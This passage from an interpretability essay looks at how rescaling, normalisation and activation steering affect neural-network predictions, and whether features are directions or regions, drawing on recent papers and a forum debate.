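In *Neural Networks Use Distance Metrics*, Alan Oursland (2024) also found that rescaling had little effect on accuracy. He wanted to know whether a large activation means that a feature is strongly present, or whether the input's distance from a neuron's threshold is what matters. He trained networks with one hidden layer on the MNIST digits, some with ReLU and some with the absolute-value function, and repeated each experiment 20 times. Then he multiplied the hidden activations by factors from 1% to 1,000%.

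Accuracy stayed at about 98% for ReLU networks and 99% for absolute value networks at scaling factors from 10% to 200%. Adding a constant to the activations reduced accuracy far more. The ReLU networks kept their accuracy only for shifts between −3% and +2% of each neuron's range, and the absolute value networks only for shifts within 1% in either direction. Oursland took these results as support for the idea that networks measure distances.

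Oursland was surprised that scaling did so little, and suggested LogSoftmax as a possible cause. This function, part of the training loss, turns logits into the logarithms of probabilities by subtracting the same number from each. Logits of 5 and 4 become −0.31 and −1.31, and doubled logits of 10 and 8 become −0.13 and −2.13, so the first class leads in both cases. LogSoftmax can never change which class is highest, so it can't explain why accuracy stayed the same. Oursland himself noted that it didn't explain why accuracy fell when he shrank the activations much further.

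The architecture explains both results. Oursland applied the factor just before the activation function, and ReLU and absolute value are both positively homogeneous, so the output layer's weighted sums scale by the same factor. Only the ten output biases don't scale. If they are small compared with the weighted sums, a factor of 0.1 or 2 changes almost nothing, while a factor of 0.01 makes them a hundred times larger relative to those sums.

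The scaling test is therefore weak evidence for Oursland's theory, since almost any accurate network of this shape would pass it. We also can't infer much from it about InceptionV1, because a vector rescaled at inception3a still goes through dozens of layers with their own constants.

### Between the first layer and the last

Geng and colleagues found that lowering the contrast of a ResNet-50's input image to a tenth cut accuracy by 28 percentage points. Stretching the network's last hidden vector by a factor of 2.7 or more had no visible effect on accuracy. The two tests differ in direction as well as position, since one shrank the values and the other stretched them. But the bias identity does predict a smaller effect at the last vector, because only the final biases act on it.

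There is hardly any evidence about the layers in between, which are the interesting ones. Djurisic and colleagues tried ASH at several depths and found that its performance depended on where they placed it. But ASH removes most of the activations before it scales the rest, so a change of class could come from either step. There seems to be no study that rescales one layer at a time in a ResNet or a vision transformer and counts how many images change class.

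For ResNets with batch normalisation, we would guess that sensitivity to rescaling falls towards the output as fewer constants remain, though not necessarily steadily. Vision transformers need a separate argument because they normalise differently.

### What LayerNorm and RMSNorm remove

A transformer is the type of network behind nearly all language models and many recent image classifiers. It keeps one vector for each token, which is a piece of a word or a patch of an image, and passes these vectors through a stack of blocks. The running vector for a token is its residual stream. In the most common design, called pre-norm, each block reads a normalised copy of the stream and adds its output to the original. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) writes this as

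*h*_new = *h* + *F*(Norm(*h*)),

where *h* is the stream, *F* is everything the block computes, and Norm is either LayerNorm or RMSNorm.

LayerNorm takes the average μ and the standard deviation σ of the numbers in one token's vector. As *Vision Transformers for Single Image Dehazing* (2022) gives the formula, each number *x* becomes

γ · (*x* − μ)/σ + β,

with a learned scale γ and a learned shift β. RMSNorm skips the average and the shift. It divides by the root mean square, which is the square root of the average of the squared numbers.

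Take the vector (1, 1, 7, 7). Its average is 4 and its standard deviation is 3, so LayerNorm gives (−1, −1, 1, 1) before the learned scale and shift. Its root mean square is 5, so RMSNorm gives (0.2, 0.2, 1.4, 1.4). Doubling the vector to (2, 2, 14, 14) doubles the average, the standard deviation and the root mean square, and both outputs stay exactly the same. The next block can't tell that anyone has rescaled the vector. (Real implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator, which matters only for vectors close to zero.)

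LayerNorm removes the scale of its input before adding its constant, β, whereas batch normalisation with stored averages does not remove the scale. So the biases inside a block, which allow rescaling to change the classification in InceptionV1, do not have this effect in a pre-norm transformer.

RMSNorm protects against rescaling only when the whole vector is multiplied by the same factor. If we multiply just the last number of (1, 1, 7, 7) by ten, the root mean square rises from 5 to about 35, so the other three numbers come out of RMSNorm about a seventh as large as before. *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026) derives this effect for video-generating transformers, where a few very large activations reduce the relative weight of the rest.

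### Why the scale still matters

Normalisation hides the scale from what a block reads, but not from the stream to which the block adds its output. Suppose the next block adds *u*. Normally the stream becomes *h* + *u*. If a researcher first rescales *h* by α, the block reads the same input and adds the same *u*, so the stream becomes

α*h* + *u* = α(*h* + *u*/α).

The next normalisation removes the factor in front, but the division by α inside the bracket remains. The same step works for every later block. In a pre-norm transformer, rescaling the stream by α therefore has the same effect on the model's output as dividing every later block's output by α. In the ReLU network, rescaling amounted to dividing every later bias by α, and here the block outputs take the place of the biases.

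The cat-and-dog classifier shows how this can change a prediction. Suppose the stream is (3, 1), with the cat score first and the dog score second, and the only remaining block adds (0, 3). The result is (3, 4), so the prediction is dog. If we double the stream first, the block still adds (0, 3), so the result is (6, 5) and the prediction is cat. The scores tie at α = 1.5, as they did when the 3 was a bias. A final RMSNorm without learned scales would preserve the order of the scores.

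At the extremes, a transformer behaves differently from InceptionV1. As α grows, the later blocks affect the output less, until it depends only on *h* and the final layer. Interpretability researchers already compute this output directly, using a method called the logit lens, to see what the model would predict if it stopped at the layer *h* comes from. As α shrinks towards zero, the old contents of the stream disappear, but the next block still receives the direction of *h* at full strength and adds its output. So, unlike InceptionV1, a transformer need not end up with one default class for every input.

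The effect of a moderate α depends on how large the blocks' outputs are compared with the stream. *Going deeper with Image Transformers* (2021) measured this ratio in an image transformer with 36 blocks. The ratio varied from layer to layer, and LayerScale, a learned multiplier on each block's output, made it more even. Where the ratio is small, rescaling should have little effect. Rescaling directly before the final normalisation should have no effect, because no later block adds to the stream.

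### Reading concepts from direction and from norm

If later blocks read mostly direction, training should tend to store information there. Two groups tested this in 2026 with linear probes.

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, trained probes on the activations of seven language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using data on truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment. Probes trained on activation vectors scaled to length 1 were about as accurate at every layer as probes trained on the full vectors. Probes trained on the norm alone stayed close to chance.

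Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, tested whether a probe could identify a word's part of speech from the activations of Pythia-410M, a small language model. A probe was right 82.3% of the time using the full activation vector, 81.6% using only its direction, and 29.7% using only its norm. Guessing would give 16.7%. So the norm carried a little grammatical information, but almost everything the probe could use was in the direction.

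There is also a geometric reason to expect this, which is that random vectors of a given kind tend to have nearly the same length in a space with thousands of dimensions. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, argues from this and from normalisation that a language model has to express nearly everything through direction. The argument has exceptions. Aparin and Gaintseva found that norms varied only moderately in the Llama and Qwen models but much more in Gemma, though a probe on norms did no better there.

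Probes show what information is present, but not whether the model uses it. Changing a norm could affect the output even if the norm carries no information about a concept.

### Turning and stretching by the same distance

To compare the two kinds of change fairly, Vardhan and Teja moved each activation vector the same distance δ, either by stretching or shrinking it along its own direction or by turning it in a random direction while keeping its length. Vectors in the layers they edited had norms of about 15 to 25. For a norm of 20, a distance of 5 means rescaling by 0.75 or 1.25, or turning by about 14 degrees. They made the change for every token at each of eight middle layers in turn, and measured how much the loss on 281 sentences rose above its normal value of 4.107. A rise of 0.7 halves the probability that the model typically gives to the correct next token.

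| Distance δ | Rescaling factor (norm 20) | Angle (norm 20) | Rise in loss, rescaled | Rise in loss, turned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 or 1.05 | 3° | 0.009 | 0.368 |
| 2 | 0.9 or 1.1 | 6° | 0.042 | 0.983 |
| 5 | 0.75 or 1.25 | 14° | 0.700 | 3.757 |
| 10 | 0.5 or 1.5 | 29° | 3.262 | 7.061 |

Rotating the activations slightly did about 40 times as much damage as rescaling them slightly. The gap narrowed at larger distances, partly because a model already performing near chance can't get much worse. The gap was even wider in Pythia-1.4B, a larger model from the same family.

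Normalisation doesn't remove all the effects of rescaling. Changing the vectors' scale by 5% did almost nothing, but changes of 25%, repeated over eight layers, halved the probability of the correct token. The rescaled vectors were 5 units from their originals at the first edited layer and about 39 units away at the last layer of the network.

A second test is closer to the cougar experiment because the model has to make a choice. Vardhan and Teja gave the model 200 pairs of sentences that differ in whether the verb agrees with the subject, and counted how often the model gave the correct sentence the higher probability. It did so for 89.5% of pairs when its vectors were unchanged. After changes of size 5, it did so for 87.9% with turned vectors and 69.1% with rescaled ones. Rescaling must therefore have changed the model's choice on at least a fifth of the pairs.

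This reversal is hard to explain. Vardhan and Teja suggest that the norm records how deep a word sits in the sentence's grammatical structure. They found a correlation of 0.142 between the two, which would account for only about 2% of the variation in the norm. They also restored the clean outputs of individual components. Restoring attention, the part of a block that moves information between tokens, undid more of the damage from turning (28% against 15%), and restoring LayerNorm undid more of the damage from rescaling (30% against 14%). About 70% of each effect remains unexplained.

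The results also differ between models. In OPT-1.3B, which uses LayerNorm, turning the activations again did far more damage to the loss than rescaling them. In TinyLlama-1.1B, which uses RMSNorm, rescaling did about five times as much damage as turning when the changes were small. Vardhan and Teja suspect that the type of normalisation explains the difference, but TinyLlama is only one model and differs from the others in many other ways. RMSNorm also removes scale as completely as LayerNorm does. Other researchers got results suggesting that direction matters more than scale in larger models with RMSNorm, such as Llama and Mistral.

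### The norm as a temperature

The most direct test of pure rescaling in language models is in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (Haim and McNamee, 2026). Haim and McNamee put 144 questions, such as what month comes four months after March, to Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each question had one of twelve answers. At the last token, they replaced the activation vector's direction with the average direction for a different answer and kept the norm. In the last third of the layers, this shifted the logits towards the new answer. When they instead kept the direction and rescaled the vector to the average norm for the other answer, there was no effect beyond noise at any layer. Questions about days and hours gave the same pattern.

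The second result probably covers only rescaling factors close to 1, because the average norms for "May" and "June" are probably similar. Vardhan and Teja also found little damage at factors close to 1, and a classifier would not be expected to switch from cougar to cheetah at α = 1.02.

Haim and McNamee attribute their finding to the last layer. If the logits are *W*‖*h*‖*ĥ*, where ‖*h*‖ is the norm of *h* and *ĥ* is its direction, the norm multiplies every logit equally, so a larger norm raises the model's confidence without changing the order of the logits. Lowering a language model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, has the same effect, so the norm acts as an inverse temperature.

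The explanation ignores biases, which is reasonable for most current language models, but it also ignores the final normalisation. Llama, Mistral and Qwen models apply RMSNorm just before the last layer, so rescaling the residual stream before that step changes neither the order of the logits nor the temperature. The norm of the activations acts as a temperature only after RMSNorm, by which point a learned scale has already set that norm.

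*Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) describes a network designed to store the direction and norm of the residual stream separately. Each layer takes only the direction as input and rotates it slightly. At the output, the network compares the direction with each token's vector, and the stored norm sets the temperature. Multiplying the stored norm by a positive number could therefore make a prediction more or less confident, but could never change which token ranks first.

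In ordinary models, the norm can affect fluency even when it barely affects content. Aparin and Gaintseva picked a concept, such as positive sentiment, and turned the residual stream towards its direction at every token, three quarters of the way through the model. Turning it as far as a cosine similarity of 0.7 made the text much less fluent. Stretching the turned vectors by a factor of 1.2 lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by a factor of about 1.8, but changed how strongly the concept showed in the output by no more than about 2.5 percentage points.

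One suggested explanation is that a longer vector has more capacity, so the concept leaves more room for everything else. This is hard to reconcile with normalisation, which removes the vector's length before the next block processes it. Stretching the vector does make the outputs of later blocks count for less, because they are added to a larger residual stream. Perhaps those blocks respond badly to such an unusual input, and the stretch limits the harm. Neither explanation has been tested directly yet.

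The effect of length also depended on the method. When Aparin and Gaintseva added a fixed vector to every token, restoring the original length afterwards made little difference.

Guda's experiments support the same conclusion as the others. He studied eighteen models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, and separated the few directions in the activations that most affect the next token from the thousands that hardly affect it. Interventions on the component along the larger group showed that the model needs this component, and that its influence comes from its direction, not its magnitude. This test differs somewhat from the cougar example, because changing the length of only one component also changes the direction of the whole vector.

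### How behaviour responds to an added vector

Far more researchers add vectors to a language model's activations than rescale them. In activation steering, they take the average activation vector for prompts that show some behaviour, subtract the average for prompts that don't, and add the difference *v* to the stream while the model runs:

*h* → *h* + *m* · *v*.

The number *m* is the steering strength. Small values do little and large ones produce nonsense, and recent work describes what happens in between.

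Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, steered Llama-3.1-8B towards personas, such as a psychopathic one. They asked the model whether it would make various statements and recorded the probability of the answer that fits the persona. As the steering strength *m* rose, this probability followed an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. A sigmoid results when each unit of strength adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability to the alternative's. This rule, together with a term for the number of examples in the prompt, predicted the model's behaviour at strengths left out of the fit with a correlation of 0.98.

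The rule held only for steering strengths from roughly −3 to 3 for some personas and −1.5 to 1.5 for others. Bigelow and colleagues think that stronger steering pushes the activations into a region where the model's representation of the concept no longer applies. The range where the rule holds resembles the distribution of validity that Black and colleagues wanted for directions, and Bigelow and colleagues measured its limits for a few vectors in one model.

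*Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) reports that a small Llama model's accuracy on two reasoning tests rose as the steering strength increased, then fell at the largest setting.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain how both shapes can arise, using a simplified model in which the steered vector goes straight to the logits, so each token's logit changes at a constant rate as *m* grows. In a made-up example, three tokens have logits 4, 2 + *m* and −2 + 2*m*. The second token's probability rises from about 12% at *m* = 0 to 58% at *m* = 3. Then the third token overtakes it because its logit grows faster, and the second token's probability falls to 27% at *m* = 5 and 2% at *m* = 8.

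In the theory, the probability of most tokens rises and then falls as steering gets stronger, and only the fastest-growing tokens keep rising. Tokens unrelated to the target concept peak earlier than tokens that express it. The total probability of the concept can therefore follow a sigmoid even though most of its tokens rise and fall. At high strengths a few tokens have nearly all the probability, which would explain why heavily steered models repeat themselves. The theory makes the unrealistic assumption that every token belongs to exactly one concept, but tests on eleven language models supported its predictions.

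### Why adding a vector is not rescaling

Adding *m* · *v* usually changes both the direction and the length of the stream. The next block reads only the change in direction, and how far the vector turns depends on how long it was to begin with. If we rescale the stream by α and then add *m* · *v*, the result is

α*h* + *m* · *v* = α(*h* + (*m*/α) · *v*),

which the next block reads as *h* with steering of strength *m*/α. Doubling the length of the stream has the same effect on that block as halving the strength. Rescaling alone changes nothing for it, but rescaling and steering together interact.

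This makes raw steering strengths hard to compare between models. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) found that larger models in the Qwen3 family seemed easier to steer when the layer and raw strength were fixed. But the length of the added vector varied between 12% and 27% of the stream's norm, with no clear relation to model size. When they set the strength as a fraction of the norm and chose the layer and strength on separate data, they found no significant trend with model size. Measured this way, the effect of steering rose to a peak at low to medium strengths and then declined.

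In steering, the direction of *h* + *m* · *v* approaches that of *v* as *m* grows, whatever the prompt, so what the next block reads at that token contains less and less of the prompt. Pure rescaling by a positive factor can't do this to the next block at any strength, because it changes only how much the blocks after it can add.

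## Does scale sensitivity refute the view that features are directions?

If rescaling the activations changes the class, that counts against the strong version of the features-as-directions view, in which a direction means the same thing at every length. In the weak version, a direction keeps its meaning within roughly the range of lengths that ordinary inputs produce at that layer. Black and colleagues argued against the strong version, which they called naive.

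Most researchers now call the general view the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 447 new papers that used the name in 2025, up from two in 2022. In that literature, "strong" and "weak" usually refer to a different distinction, between the claim that all features are directions and the claim that some are. Neither claim is about length, so someone could believe that every feature is a direction within a usual range of lengths, or that a handful of features are directions at any length.

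### The argument in premises

Black and colleagues did not set out their argument formally, but it comes to this:

1. If an activation vector's direction alone fixes its meaning, rescaling the vector changes only the intensity of that meaning.
2. If only the intensity changes, the predicted class stays the same.
3. For some images and some values of α, rescaling changes the predicted class.
4. Therefore direction alone does not fix an activation vector's meaning at every length.

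The argument is valid, and nobody disputes its third premise. If the first two are also true, the strong version is false, because one counterexample refutes a claim about every length. The argument doesn't depend on the cougar example, since in a network with biases, nearly every image must change class as α approaches zero.

An argument against the weak version would need to replace the third premise with the claim that the class changes while the vector still has a length that photographs ordinarily produce. Black and colleagues did not report those lengths. Vardhan and Teja's language-model results come closer, since they changed some of a model's choices by rescaling vectors by about a quarter. That may be within ordinary variation, but they repeated the edit at eight layers.

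The first premise assumes that intensity is measured from zero. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, write an activation vector as a constant vector plus the sum of its features:

*h* = *b* + *x*₁*W*₁ + *x*₂*W*₂ + …

Here *b* is part of the description of the activations, not one of the network's biases. Multiplying *h* by α multiplies every strength *x*ᵢ by α, as intended, but also multiplies *b*. The result is the vector with stronger features plus an extra (α − 1)*b*, which corresponds to no feature.

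Suppose the constant part *b* is (0, 2) and the fur feature has direction (1, 0) and strength 3, so *h* = (3, 2). Making the picture "twice as furry" should give (6, 2), but doubling *h* gives (6, 4) because it also doubles *b*. If real activations have a sizeable constant part, the cougar experiment changed more than intensity. A fairer test would subtract *b*, rescale the remainder and add *b* back. Researchers would first have to choose *b*, and the average activation is an obvious choice but not the only one.

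The second premise assumes that the predicted class shows what the hidden vector means. This is a strong assumption at inception3a, where the features are mostly lines and curves. Someone could reply that the stretched vector still represents the same lines and curves, only stronger, and that the later layers respond to it differently. This reply defines a direction's meaning by the inputs that produce it, while the premise defines it by what the rest of the network does with it. Rescaling can make the two definitions disagree because it produces vectors that may not correspond to any input.

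### Is the result a surprise?

One commenter on the original forum post found the result unsurprising because stretching a feature past its range in the training data gives the later layers inputs they never learned to handle, so they may well behave oddly. Sharkey, one of the paper's two lead authors, replied that this was one of many ways to see that the result is unsurprising. He said that he and his colleagues used the experiment only to show that the result would surprise someone who views features as directions without limiting that view to a distribution on which it holds.

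This reply is no longer an argument that the weak version is false, only a complaint that the view needs a range of activation lengths and doesn't specify one. The complaint is fair, but many useful generalisations have the same gap. Hooke's law, that a spring stretches in proportion to the force on it, holds only up to a limit. The law doesn't specify that limit, so engineers measure it for each material. Researchers could likewise measure the lengths of activation vectors over a large set of photographs and use those as the range.

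Researchers must fix such a range before they look at where the class changes. Otherwise they could always draw it to exclude the changes, and no result could count against the weak version. The range must also depend on direction, because a vector whose norm is ordinary for the layer as a whole can still be far longer than any vector a photograph produces in that direction.

Lee and colleagues make a related criticism of the whole hypothesis, arguing that a claim of linear representation is well defined only for a stated model, place in the model, definition of the feature and evaluation dataset. They don't list activation length, but the choice of dataset also determines a range of lengths. By their standard, a claim tested on ordinary photographs is already a version of the weak claim.

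The same commenter also proposed finding the edge of the range by measuring how much the later layers' derivative changes between the original vector and the rescaled one, instead of counting the borders between linear regions. The derivative is the rate at which the outputs respond to small changes in the vector. This measure would also work for smooth activation functions, where borders are blurred. But it can miss a class change. In the cat-and-dog example with no hidden neurons, the label changes even though the derivative is the same everywhere.

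### Evidence from ordinary activations

The objection about range would no longer be convincing if a single direction turned out to have several meanings among activations that real inputs produce. Black and colleagues looked for this in GPT2-small, a small language model. They converted activations from one layer to spline codes and clustered similar codes. They also used matrix factorisation to find 64 directions in the same activations, and plotted how closely the members of each cluster aligned with each direction. They had predicted that a direction with several meanings would overlap with several regions that each have a single meaning, and reported that the evidence supported this.

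However, they measured the match by cosine similarity, which is the same for all vectors on a ray, whatever their length. So the plots can show clusters at different angles from a direction, but they can't show one direction changing its meaning as the vector gets longer.

A commenter wrote that it would be unsurprising if a network mapped similar inputs to nearby activation vectors. Strong evidence for the polytope view, in the commenter's opinion, would be to project the activations onto one direction and find that the resulting values form separate clusters, each with a clear meaning. Sharkey replied that the clustering of GPT2-small used the full 3,072-number vectors. That clustering supports the unsurprising claim. Projecting onto one direction would directly test the strong version, since it would show whether, for example, low values along a direction go with one topic and high values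 with another, at activation lengths the model really uses.

### What nonlinear steps are for

Black and colleagues thought it was a problem for the view that features are directions that rescaling one layer's activations can change the direction in later layers. A second commenter thought this misread the view. Researchers who hold it, the commenter argued, look for directions in the spaces between nonlinear steps and don't claim that the network is linear. Each nonlinear step turns some meaningful directions into new ones, whereas a linear layer could only mix the old ones. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the nonlinear steps do, as this commenter did in a study of how a network learned modular addition.

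The view that features are directions still holds as a description of what a layer stores, but it isn't enough to predict what the network will do. If later layers turn a direction into evidence for cougar at one length and for cheetah at three times that length, someone who knows only the direction can't predict the label. They also need to know the length, or the thresholds that the later neurons apply to it.

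The second commenter also pointed out that transformers apply LayerNorm whenever a block reads the residual stream. This is harmless if features are directions, because normalisation preserves the direction. If meaning depended on the linear region, normalisation could push a vector out of its region and change its meaning. This would be hard for the network to control, because the scaling factor depends on every other feature present. Training should therefore favour meaningful directions over meaningful regions.

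Sharkey agreed that this pressure seemed reasonable, and said that he and his colleagues hadn't thought much about LayerNorm. He added that a network can have both regions and directions. If every border passes through the origin, every region extends outwards without limit, so regions are essentially directions. But he expected explanations to have to include the nonlinearities somewhere, because each layer remains nonlinear even if LayerNorm creates a bias towards directions.

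His point about the origin needs one more condition. When all the borders pass through the origin, a rescaled vector never leaves its region, and its logits are α*Vh* + *a*. Every region touches the origin and the logits are continuous, so *a* is the same in all regions. But *a* can still favour one class over another, so regions behave like directions only if its entries are also equal across classes.

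A later forum post, *Because of LayerNorm, Directions in GPT-2 MLP Layers are Monosemantic*, uses the LayerNorm point to argue against the polytope view of transformers. The post calls a set of vectors monosemantic if a block's MLP layer, which applies neurons to each token separately, applies the same affine map to all of them. Since LayerNorm removes differences in length before vectors reach the MLP layer, each direction is monosemantic by this definition. The post concludes that removing LayerNorm could make models harder to interpret, though some researchers hoped it would make them easier to interpret.

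The proof is sound but limited. It shows that the layer applies the same affine map, which is a much narrower claim than that the vector means the same thing to a person, and it holds for one layer at a time. When a reader asked, the post's writer agreed that the proof does not apply when several features are added together, since the others might push the normalised vector into a different region. Real activations nearly always contain several features, so the proof covers scaling the whole vector but not scaling one feature in it. The writer suggested testing how smoothly the layer's output changes as a vector rotates towards a chosen direction.

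Normalisation is also nonlinear. Dividing (3, 0) and (0, 4) by their norms gives (1, 0) and (0, 1), which add up to (1, 1). Adding the original vectors first gives (3, 4), which normalises to (0.6, 0.8). So normalisation removes the effect of length but does not preserve the addition of features. *Re-Examining LayerNorm* argues that neither directions nor polytopes help much in understanding normalisation, because it keeps the direction of vectors but bends lines and planes. The paper adds that a network can learn to classify handwritten digits with LayerNorm as its only nonlinearity.

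### When a longer vector should get a different label

The second premise, that a change of intensity should not change the class, fails for some ordinary categories. A computer screen can show brown with red, green and blue values of (150, 75, 0). Multiplying them by 1.7 gives (255, 127.5, 0), which is orange. The two vectors have the same direction and differ only in length, so a network that named colours from these values would have to change its answer with length to be correct.

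The direction in this example always represents the same hue, and the label changes because it depends on both hue and brightness. A change of class under rescaling can therefore be a correct use of the vector's length, in which case it refutes neither version of the view. The cougar example might work in a similar way. Cougars are plain and cheetahs are spotted, so if part of the hidden vector measured the contrast of markings in the fur, a larger value might properly count as evidence for a cheetah. This is a guess, and the published example gives no way to check it.

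Three measurements would help to tell the correct use of length from a change of meaning. The simplest is to compare the lengths of the vectors that real photographs of cougars and cheetahs produce at the layer. If the cheetah vectors aren't longer, at least among those that point in roughly the same direction, then lengthening a cougar's vector doesn't justify classifying it as a cheetah.

Researchers could also test whether the network uses the norm by setting every photograph's activation vector at that layer to the same length, keeping its direction, and measuring accuracy. If the network made good use of length, accuracy should fall. If the common length is an ordinary one and accuracy hardly changes, the network needed little of the information in the length. The corresponding probes on language models found almost no loss from discarding the norm, but they measured what a probe could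 read rather than what the network uses.

The third measurement is the vector length at which the class changes. If the network uses length correctly, the change should occur at lengths that photographs produce, because the network could have learned what a longer vector represents only from those lengths. Beyond that range, there is no correct class to compare with the network's output.

### What researchers have said about length since 2025

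Few recent accounts of linear representation fully adopt the strong version. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, calls the hypothesis a useful approximation in some settings rather than a universal law. But researchers have not agreed on what an activation's length along a direction measures.

On one common view, an activation's projection onto a feature direction tracks how much of a property is present. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) describes this relation as monotonic, meaning that the property becomes more present as the projection grows. This expectation is weak enough to be compatible with the cougar result. In the made-up network whose classification changed from cougar to cheetah, both logits rise with α throughout, so each direction can behave as expected while the ranking of the two logits changes.

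*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the idea that features are directions but argues that a feature's magnitude should not always be taken, as it usually is, as the amount of that feature in the input. It holds that a direction is meaningful because training led the model to use it in its predictions. On this account, a stretched activation could have the same meaning to the model without corresponding to a more intense input.

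*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) lists two separate claims: that features have directions, and that magnitude encodes a feature's strength. One can be false even if the other is true. Braun studied steering on 36 sets of questions about a language model's behaviour and personality, and concluded that steering is unreliable when a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. A steering vector can therefore fail at modest strengths, even if the activations stay within their usual range.

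Others think that length has a separate function from direction. Vardhan and Teja proposed an extended hypothesis for transformers with LayerNorm, in which direction mostly governs where attention moves information and length adjusts how intensely the model processes it. They call it a working hypothesis and doubt that it covers models with RMSNorm. Lee and colleagues report a counterexample to the idea that length only measures intensity, from a 2024 study by Csordás and colleagues of GRUs, an older type of language network. These networks stored a token's position as distance from the centre, in concentric layers like an onion's. This example involves no artificial stretching.

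Yao and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement comes from treating several hypotheses as one. Some researchers think of a feature as a displacement, a vector added to an activation, whose length matters. Others think of it as a direction, which has no length. Yao and colleagues point to a study of refusal by Arditi and colleagues, who computed one vector from the difference between average activations. In one experiment, Arditi and colleagues added the vector to activations at its full length to change the model's behaviour. In another, they scaled it to length 1 and removed the part of the activations along it. Both interventions worked, and they reported both as evidence for a single refusal direction, although only the first depends on the vector's length. Yao and colleagues criticise the habit of leaving this difference unstated, not either operation.

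The clearest recent challenge to unlimited length comes from *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2026), in which Fel, Wang and colleagues studied DINOv2, an image model trained on unlabelled pictures. They first assumed that features are directions and trained a sparse autoencoder to describe each image patch with at most eight of 32,000 concepts. The autoencoder reproduced more than 88% of the variation in the activations, so the assumption worked quite well. But the directions were less evenly spread than the theory of nearly perpendicular features predicts, and some concepts were present almost everywhere.

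These departures led them to propose instead that a concept is a region around a typical example, or landmark, and that an activation expresses the concept by lying close to that landmark. They base this on how attention works. Each of several parallel attention heads outputs a weighted average of vectors, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1, so its output can't leave the smallest convex shape containing those vectors. If a head averages (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), its output must stay inside the triangle with those corners. The point (1, 2) lies inside and can be stretched by up to a third before it crosses the edge, but doubling it gives (2, 4), which no choice of weights could produce. The model then adds the heads' outputs, and the set of possible sums is also bounded.

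For a concept of this kind, the distribution of validity would be part of the definition, because the region's shape limits how far a vector can stretch in each direction before it leaves the region. Black and colleagues said the directions view lacked such a limit. Here it comes from the averaging in attention instead of from neurons switching on and off. Fel and colleagues offer this account as a working hypothesis with preliminary support. It covers only what attention heads add to the residual stream, and the model's MLP layers add to that stream too. Lee and colleagues list another study from 2025, by Walker and colleagues, that also found DINOv2 representing a concept by closeness to a central point.

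Sharkey has since turned from activations to weights. In an interview for AXRP's *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025), he discussed a method, developed with Lucius Bushnaq and others, that splits up a network's weights. Bushnaq, in *All of Lucius Bushnaq's Comments + Replies*, names two assumptions that interpretability researchers often make: that a single number captures each feature, and that a linear projection can recover that number from the activation vector. He argues against the further idea that a model's features must form a dictionary from which its activations can be rebuilt. His example is a model that represents a thousand animals and fifty attributes, and stores each animal as a sum of particular amounts of each attribute. The model can then read "elephant" either as an animal or as a list of properties.

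Experiments could test the remaining disagreement between the direction and region views. If a concept is an unbounded direction, pushing an activation further along it should keep strengthening the concept. If it is a region, the concept should strengthen up to the region's edge and then fade or turn into something else, at a distance that researchers could estimate beforehand from ordinary images. In a model like DINOv2, they would have to push one concept at a time, because normalisation largely cancels any rescaling of the whole vector before the next block processes it.

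## Which invariances should an interpretability method have?

Black and colleagues wanted units of description whose meaning stays the same when activations are rescaled, and also a way to tell when an activation vector has left the range in which its direction is reliable. It is hard to have both, because a description that is the same at every length can't be used to tell when a vector has become too long. So we need a rule for which changes a description should ignore.

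### The same computation should get the same description

A reasonable rule is that a description of a network should change when, and only when, the network's computation changes. Stability alone is not enough, because a method that described every activation vector as "animal" would be stable but useless.

Some changes to a network's weights change its hidden activations but leave all its outputs the same. In *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, Karasan (2026) defines stability precisely: a statistic that researchers interpret as a property of the model must keep the same value under every such change that the architecture allows. A statistic that fails this test describes only one of the network's equivalent versions. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) makes the same point about weights, and distinguishes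 invariant quantities, which don't change, from equivariant ones, which change in a known way. A feature's direction should be equivariant, so that if every activation vector rotates, the direction rotates with them.

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) proposes deriving interpretability methods from symmetries, meaning transformations that leave a result unchanged. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects that a definition of interpretability based on symmetries doesn't specify how a violated symmetry would make an existing method fail in practice. It adds that such a definition could lead researchers to overlook structure that affects a model's behaviour but lacks the symmetries people find convenient.

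Karasan's experiments partly answer the objection about practical failures. They concern a procedure that uses a language model's activations to judge whether a retrieved text contains the evidence needed to answer a question. To decide how many principal components (directions of greatest variation) to keep, the procedure shuffles each coordinate independently across the tokens and keeps a component only if it varies more than the matching component of the shuffled data. Rotating the activations and adjusting the weights to compensate doesn't change how much the real components vary, but it changes the individual coordinates and therefore the shuffled data.

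In a control that isolated this effect, the number of components changed for 1,141 of 1,200 texts. Across five models and three subject areas, the rotations changed a median of 26% of the procedure's verdicts. Reshuffling with a different random seed changed none of 1,200 verdicts. Scores that don't depend on the coordinates separated the two kinds of text about as well.

### Four transformations

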